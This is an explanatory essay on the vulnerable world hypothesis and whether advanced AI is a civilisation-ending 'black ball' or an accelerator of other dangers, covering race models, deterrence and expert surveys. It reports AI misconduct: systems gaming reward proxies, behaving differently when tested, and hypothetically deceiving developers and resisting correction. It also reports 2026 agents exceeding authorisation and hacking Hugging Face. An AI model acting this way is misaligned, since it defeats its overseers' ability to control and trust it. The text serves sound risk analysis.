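# Advanced AI as a possible "black ball" technology and as an accelerator of other dangerous technologies

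## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the term in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He wanted a way to think about inventions that humanity could not survive without changing, and about what those changes would have to be. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks disagreement over this idea underlies many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. He advises readers to consider the hypothesis on its own merits before bringing in AI, which seems right because very little in the model depends on AI.

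The worry predates the term "vulnerable world hypothesis". In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to give individuals enormous destructive power without the need for rare materials or large facilities, and he wanted humanity to give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies. Nielsen says that many other authors discussed the idea before 2019, but he knows of no in-depth analysis earlier than Bostrom's.

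### The urn

Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, while grey balls are moderately harmful or mix good with harm. People have drawn a great many balls so far, most of them white, and the total effect on humanity has been very good. As evidence, Bostrom cites the roughly thousandfold growth in population over ten thousand years and the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries.

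Nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that anyone has been especially careful. Because people cannot un-invent a technology and return its ball to the urn, a civilisation that keeps drawing is in effect betting that the urn contains no black ball.

A black ball destroys the civilisation *that invents it*. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them, so humanity as a whole did not draw a black ball. "Technology" here could in principle include scientific ideas, organisational techniques and even ideologies, as well as machines. The urn is a rough picture, which Bostrom amends later in the article.

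### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom shows what a black ball might look like by altering the history of nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went out and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking. Physicists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and costly to make. Bostrom imagines them discovering instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

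If Szilard keeps quiet, other physicists will stumble on the same thing, but if he asks them to stop their research, he has to explain why, and then more people know. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists who have lost their field wonder what the secret is. Some work it out, and some of those tell their friends. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists elsewhere make the discovery independently.

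The government could try to restrict the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere, and people start destroying cities. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the police shoot people for owning banned objects. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another. The danger remains even then, because anyone who rediscovers sheet glass and electric current can make the weapons again.

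In the real world, the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb was making the fissile material, not obtaining enough energy. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion, bought as electricity at about five cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost on the order of $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs during the war, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. The difficulty of making fissile material protected humanity, but nobody in 1933 had arranged for it to be difficult.

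### The hypothesis

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently exits what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

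- **Limited preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where states think their vital security interests are at stake.
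- **Diverse motivations.** The world holds a large population of people and states with the usual wide range of human motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

This describes the present world. The "anarchy" is a matter of degree, and it exists both between states and within them. Governments cannot reliably restrain one another, and even a well-run state cannot prevent every murder. At present a murderer can kill only so many people. The hypothesis concerns what happens when policing is just as imperfect but destructive power is much greater.

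"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people, which is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression would not have qualified, because estimates put the drop in world output at no more than 15 per cent, and most of that loss was regained in a few years.

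Bostrom sets the bar well below extinction because he is asking when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and a lesser catastrophe would be enough. People who distrust government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if the alternative were the occasional loss of a whole region.

This choice means that a disaster that killed one person in six would satisfy the hypothesis, even though civilisation might survive it. The phrase "destroys the civilisation that invents it" suggests something worse, and even careful readers conflate the hypothesis with a claim about extinction. Nielsen's loose summary, for example, has intelligent species wiping themselves out. Bostrom calls this much stronger claim the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis and mostly sets it aside. The difference matters when weighing evidence, because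 a good argument that no technology could kill everyone would weaken the existential version but leave the ordinary one more or less untouched.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He took the same position two years later in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a version for general readers written with van der Merwe.

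It is not obvious what would settle the question. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, which are far too many to search, and that the harm a technology can do depends on what else surrounds it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. He thinks people cannot test the hypothesis in the usual sense, but can still judge it more or less plausible as they learn about the world.

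Nielsen proposes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. This is not the strict negation of Bostrom's claim, so positions in between are possible. Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts hold the friendly position without ever having argued for it.

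### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. No single person in the story could bring down civilisation, because even someone who can easily make one bomb would struggle to carry hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The damage adds up because hundreds of people each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate.

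Bostrom thinks it plausible that no punishment would deter some small share of people, more than one in a million, whether out of hatred, nihilism, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Even if only one in twenty of those built a working bomb, there would be 400 explosions.

A technology can be much harder to use than this and still be Type-1. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a single bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom doubts that this would quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same effort produced a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough, and he would expect civilisation to be gone within a few years. Groups that might try have existed, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo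 and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. Whether a technology meets this standard depends roughly on the expected number of attacks multiplied by the damage from each.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković stresses in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that experience turns people into members of the apocalyptic residual, and he proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies have radicalised a significant fraction of them. Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

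Nobody knows whether it would take one willing attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with a future black ball, and Bostrom spreads his expectations roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude. Halving the residual averts disaster only if the number needed lies between the old size and half the old size. That band is 0.3 of an order of magnitude wide (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the number needed could fall anywhere across a range of three to six orders of magnitude, the band contains between 5 and 10 per cent of the cases.

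Type-2 vulnerabilities arise when ordinary motives encourage actions that lead to disaster, so they do not require an apocalyptic residual. Bostrom divides them by who does the damage.

In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilisation and face incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so whoever attacked first could expect retaliation. Many strategists credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. If some technology had made submarines easy to track, and missile launches had been very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have come through relatively unscathed and the other would have been destroyed. Even if neither government wanted war, each would have had a reason to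 strike first, because it would have known that the other was frightened and might do the same.

In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. The example is "worse global warming". Suppose the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the emissions now expected to warm the planet by about 3°C would instead warm it by 15 or 20°C. No driver or electricity user could cause the catastrophe alone, and all of them would still have their usual reasons to drive and use electricity.

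Bostrom also gives a more abstract case, in which a private action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to persuade half of humanity, partly because people give so little to global charity. For someone earning $30,000 a year, that is under $300.

The remaining category is **Type-0**, where a technology carries a hidden risk and the default outcome of discovering it is accidental devastation. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and judged the chance negligible. The more realistic worry is a mistake in the analysis. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test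 of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatonnes, and 8 at most. The bomb yielded 15 megatonnes because one of its two lithium isotopes, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more than the other.

A case is Type-0 only if the disaster comes from bad luck rather than rivalry. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits exceeded the costs. If they knew of a risk and pressed on for fear that a competitor would get there first, the vulnerability is Type-2a, even though nobody intended any destruction. Bostrom and van der Merwe leave Type-0 out of their version and keep the other three.

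### Stabilisation

None of this implies that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can open and then close again, for instance when someone develops an affordable defence. And even while one stays open, the hypothesis only predicts devastation *if* development continues and *unless* the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. Changing the world's order enough that an existing vulnerability does not end in catastrophe is what Bostrom calls stabilisation. He lists four possible routes, and each of them removes one of the conditions on which the prediction rests:

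- Restrict technological development, so that humanity does not attain the dangerous capabilities.
- Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population of actors with the full human range of them.
- Establish extremely effective preventive policing, which in his most extreme illustration means surveillance of everyone, all the time.
- Establish effective global governance, able to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

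## The view that advanced AI is itself a black ball

Most of the examples in the 2019 article are imaginary, and few involve AI. But in a footnote, Bostrom describes how a race to build superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task) could create a Type-2a vulnerability in the real world. Other writers have described dangers from AI that fit the remaining types.

Together, these dangers make the strongest case for calling advanced AI a black ball. Superintelligence might devastate civilisation in several different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. The claim has to be about future systems, since people already use AI on a vast scale and it has not devastated civilisation. Not everyone who worries about AI accepts the claim. Nielsen, for example, does not think losing control of AI is the root of the problem.

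### A race to be first

Bostrom introduces the AI race with an example based on the first nuclear test. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. If they had instead left a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and might have decided to run the risk. This is a Type-2a case because rivalry gives both sides a reason to gamble, even though neither wants destruction.

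A leading AI developer could face a similar choice between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful. The footnote cites a mathematical model of this situation, which first appeared in the technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team without rivals would choose total safety, and all the danger in the model comes from competition.

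The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The teams also have some degree of enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

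Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if µ is at least *en*.

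With two teams, µ = 1.5 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With five teams it is 70 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability ("private") or everyone's ("public"). At µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private | Public |
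|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risk. In the private case with two teams and full enmity, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. In the public case, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk and overtake it. Closer races are therefore more dangerous. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

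At lower enmity, however, public information can be safer than private information, as the table shows. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when information is private and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

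Later work makes the result about information look less general. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In this model, hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, presumably because a firm cannot respond to progress it does not observe.

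Fudenberg and Koh also find that permanent racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, but not when it is high. When the hazard is low, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Firms that underestimate the hazard would therefore tend to race when they should not.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much coordination could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper models three labs developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains by finishing early but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. When the labs race, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research,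 it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If the labs still race but must each devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs chose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore does not measure how hard real labs are racing. Slowing down also does not always help. If the danger came at a constant rate from having a powerful model in use, rather than from the jump to stronger models, slower development would mean longer exposure.

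There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's previous move. The first finding resembles the private-information case above, where weak teams take the greatest risks. However, participants in an experiment have much less to lose than a company or a government.

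Whether a race is under way depends partly on who is supposed to be in it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a growing belief in the United States that it is racing China. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. However, Rendall et al. do not think that China appears bent on racing to superintelligence. Competition between companies is easier to see. Gan notes that people in the industry object to restraint, arguing that a lab that slows down may lose its lead to a rival, which is roughly the choice in the footnote.

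### AI and nuclear deterrence

AI could also create a Type-2a vulnerability by making a "safe first strike" possible. In 2019 Bostrom noted that advances in remote sensing, data processing, drones and AI were already threatening to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that a much more capable AI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every incoming missile.

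The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could thwart these efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but they point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count missiles but have only poor measures of what an AI system can do, so two sides could go to war, each expecting to win. A state losing ground might even automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

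A state might instead attack before its rival obtained superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see two reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

The Cold War also suggests that being able to find an enemy's submarines is not enough to start a war. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, in port or at sea. The United States did not attack, and a strike would not have been safe because the Soviet Union had other nuclear weapons. So this danger would become a black ball only if AI could defeat every part of an enemy's deterrent, or if a government believed that it could.

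### A danger that careful developers would miss

Both of the dangers above depend on rivalry, but a Type-0 disaster would happen even if developers had no rivals and believed their system was safe enough to use.

Rendall and colleagues explain how this might happen. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward a system for doing what they want. The reward is only a proxy, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Rewards also shape what a system does without revealing why, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and then very different behaviour after release. Tests may not expose the difference, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

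A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anybody. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals differed from those its developers intended would have reason to deceive them and resist correction. It might also use up resources that people need to live. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill, though they have nothing against ants.

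Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most confident version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and for whatever reason. If they are right, cooperation among developers would help only if it led them not to build one.

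Rendall and colleagues are much less certain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Some philosophers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system would adopt the values of an impartial and ideally rational person. But this assumes that intelligence leads to moral insight, which is controversial, and even then a system might understand morality without caring about it. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, although a system can seek power without gaining much of it.

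Such a disaster may no longer count as Type-0, because a Type-0 risk is supposed to be hidden and people have now published books about this one. If a developer knows the arguments but goes ahead for fear of a rival, the disaster belongs under Type-2a, whatever its technical cause. It would be purely Type-0 only if the developers knew the arguments, feared no rival and still underestimated the danger. People can underestimate a danger even when they know their estimate is uncertain. The scientists behind Castle Bravo knew this about theirs, but the true yield was far outside the range they allowed for.

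Rivalry and error would probably combine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, describes a development race as making technical failures more likely. Teams in a hurry may divert resources from safety and fail to recognise that their system is misaligned. They also find it harder to prevent an accidental or unauthorised release. Even a very careful developer may only postpone the problem because, as Bostrom observes about Type-0 risks in general, caution by the first developer achieves little if many careless ones quickly follow.

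### Giving away control a little at a time

People might also lose control of AI without a sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society through a long series of small decisions to let AI do more. This scenario is the clearest candidate for a Type-2b vulnerability.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind. Economies, states and cultures currently need human labour, thought and consent, which gives ordinary people some power. Workers can withdraw their labour, consumers can take their money elsewhere, and citizens can vote. These checks may weaken as AI replaces what people contribute.

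Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it. If AI does a job more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them, and no single firm's decision makes much difference to humanity. Many people and firms would presumably gain more from capable AI than the 1 per cent of income that Bostrom thought might tempt half of humanity.

Gradual disempowerment might not be "devastation" as Bostrom defines it, because he measures that by deaths and lost output. An economy run by AI could grow quickly, without anyone dying, while people lost any say in how it worked. This might still be an existential catastrophe, which he defines to include the permanent blighting of humanity's future potential. So gradual disempowerment could satisfy the existential version of the vulnerable world hypothesis without satisfying the ordinary one, even though the existential version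 is usually harder to satisfy.

Deaths could come later, from rulers willing to kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Bostrom notes that at present this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. It would be easier for a ruler who no longer needed the population because AI police could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers. He adds that the same inventions would weaken the motive, since such a ruler could stay in power without killing anyone and could support the whole population with a small fraction of a much larger national income. This is a Type-2a danger because the rulers do the damage.

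### Powerful systems in anyone's hands

AI would create a Type-1 vulnerability if it made mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. In most accounts of this danger, AI helps someone build or use another weapon, such as a pathogen, so the AI is an accelerator of a different black ball.

Advanced AI could also be a Type-1 danger in its own right. Suppose the leading developers build superintelligence safely, but a few years later anybody can build or run a version without the safeguards. One person who wanted to cause devastation might then be able to, and a careless person might cause it by accident. Bostrom regards Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors.

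Unlike making a bomb from glass and a battery, building an advanced AI system takes enormous numbers of chips, large data centres and a great deal of electricity. Using a finished system is much easier. The trained parameters of an open-weight model are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it without paying for the original training.

Publishing capability findings could end the race between labs but make this danger worse. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if all of them publish their findings immediately, because none can get ahead. But the catastrophe in that model comes from misaligned AI, not deliberate misuse. In reality, published findings would also reach the apocalyptic residual and might give dangerous capabilities to people who want to use them.

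### Whether devastation is the default

A black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation "invariably or by default", so superintelligence could be one without destroying civilisation in every case. The dispute is over whether it would do so by default, and the design of the AI and the institutions around it raise separate problems for that question.

Advanced AI could still be a black ball even if better institutions would make it safe. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens in the semi-anarchic default condition, so it covers technologies that are catastrophic there but safe elsewhere. In Gan's scenario, the same technology carries a 75 per cent risk when labs race and a 4 per cent risk when they follow a common rule.

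A better objection is that there may be many ways to build a superintelligence, some of them safe, whereas "easy nukes" had no safe version. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. If developers can find a safe design at reasonable cost, AI is not a black ball, although some kinds of AI may be. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present methods are nowhere near producing a safe design. The evidence that Rendall and colleagues review does not settle whether developers can find one, and whether AI is a black ball seems to depend more on this question than on any other.

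Some people doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. Fearon asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

Expert opinion gives some indication of how likely a catastrophe is, if one checks what the experts mean by "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It covered 24 risks over the following five years, and each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their expertise. For each of these, they distributed 100 percentage points across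 five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks that the experts judged most severe, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in the second column:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
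|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent probability under business as usual. For misaligned AI, mitigations reduced the probability by about eight percentage points, to 9 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, so it would be wrong to add the figures.

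In the survey, "catastrophic" means, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths is 1,200 times as high. His economic threshold is a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade, whereas $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. One very expensive cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic in the survey but fall far short of devastating civilisation.

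A stricter definition gives much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Even the highest of these is about one-sixtieth of the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities. The definition may not explain the whole difference, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Some of the panel had also volunteered, and volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

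The survey therefore does not directly support the claim that AI makes devastation "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires. It is not strong evidence against the claim either, because the experts considered only the period up to 2030 and the hypothesis sets no time limit.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, went beyond what their developers had authorised. Rendall and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

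Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, along with an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. If they are right, the misalignment argument no longer rests only on thought experiments. These would be real cases of the mechanism behind it, in which developers reward a proxy for what they want and the system obtains the reward in a way they did not want.

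However, the incidents do not show that the agents wanted power or meant anyone harm, since an agent that breaks a rule to obtain a reward may want only the reward. The incidents also do not show that AI systems usually behave this way, because a few cases are weak evidence of frequency unless one knows how many other runs passed without trouble. The harm also fell far short of devastation. Today's agents are not superintelligent, and people could still investigate afterwards what they had done. It is hard to say how much of this would hold for a system that was better than its developers at everything.

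The incidents make a pure Type-0 disaster somewhat less likely, because developers have now seen, without much harm being done, that their systems can behave in ways they did not intend. A race is still a danger, because a developer who has seen this evidence but still believes a less careful rival will go ahead has much the same reason to continue as before.

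## The view that AI's main danger is what it helps people discover

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would put humanity in great danger even if developers solved every problem in the last section and AI systems reliably did what their owners asked. On this view, the danger comes from the power a superintelligence gives its users, who would use it to discover and build other technologies that could destroy civilisation.

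Nielsen does not claim that the idea is new. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* used the term "hazardous deliverables" for dangerous technologies that people might develop with the help of advanced AI. It covers them in two short paragraphs, then sets them aside because its technical proposals do not address them. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) discussed the subject at greater length in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. The first of five long-term effects they discuss is faster science, which they warned could make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer while leaving regulators further behind. Nielsen adds the claim that aligning AI systems does not remove this danger and may bring it closer.

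### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists, which lets him avoid the dispute about when it will arrive. He starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is always dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or ill. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine, materials science and computing possible, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He does not think physicists could have had the benefits without the weapons.

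Superintelligence would greatly speed up this kind of understanding. If developers can make one artificial mind as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, they can make a million and run each a thousand times faster. Those minds might soon find technologies that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found.

Nielsen accepts that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, as companies already do, works fairly well for a single system. But somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and different developers will decide differently. He doubts that armed forces would accept a system that withheld knowledge from them, and many open-source developers would object on principle. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is also a much clearer training goal than a list of exceptions that people dispute and keep revising.

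Safeguards are also easier to remove than to build. Nielsen cites work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model to give far more help with pandemic pathogens. Governments also can't control AI the way they control nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials. Nielsen observes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that AI consists mostly of ideas, and that small groups with modest budgets were already outdoing GPT-3, a language model that had needed a large team and a great deal of money only a few years earlier. He concludes that developers would have to make "all ASI systems, ever" safe, which seems to require surveillance of everyone.

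*ARCHES* also predicts that one powerful system would soon be followed by many more, because its creators could make money by selling copies and rival research groups would try to reproduce its capabilities. If so, a world that had solved alignment would still contain many superintelligences, some working for people who wanted to do terrible things.

The argument seems strongest on the spread of AI systems and weakest on dual use. Nielsen says that history offers many examples of dual-use understanding, but the one he develops is quantum mechanics, which helped make nuclear weapons possible, and nuclear weapons were not a black ball. The example shows that deep understanding brings dangerous uses, but not that it brings uses civilisation cannot survive. To show that, Nielsen needs a further claim about what remains to be discovered.

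### Recipes for ruin

He fears what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy, and that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Nobody currently knows of one. His candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules.

A recipe for ruin is a much narrower idea than a black ball. A black ball can be expensive, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15 per cent of the world's population rather than 90. Even "easy nukes" may not be a recipe for ruin, since Nielsen thinks easily made nuclear weapons would not threaten humanity's existence directly, though they might set off a larger war that did. So the world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if no recipe for ruin exists. Superintelligence is not a recipe for ruin either,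 at least at first, because the first one will probably be extremely expensive, but Nielsen expects cheaper versions to follow.

Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer the many people who feel that such a recipe must be impossible because immense destruction cannot be cheap and easy to cause. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths and billions of dollars of damage, despite enormous spending on prevention. In the United States, fire cost about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion in losses, a ratio of roughly five to one.

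Fire does show that a tiny effort can cause disproportionate harm. But societies have been able to bear the losses from fire, because people had thousands of years to develop building codes and fire brigades, and because a fire that destroys one city does not spread to the rest. A recipe for ruin would have to arrive too quickly for people to adapt and spread too far for the survivors to learn from it.

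### Three separate effects

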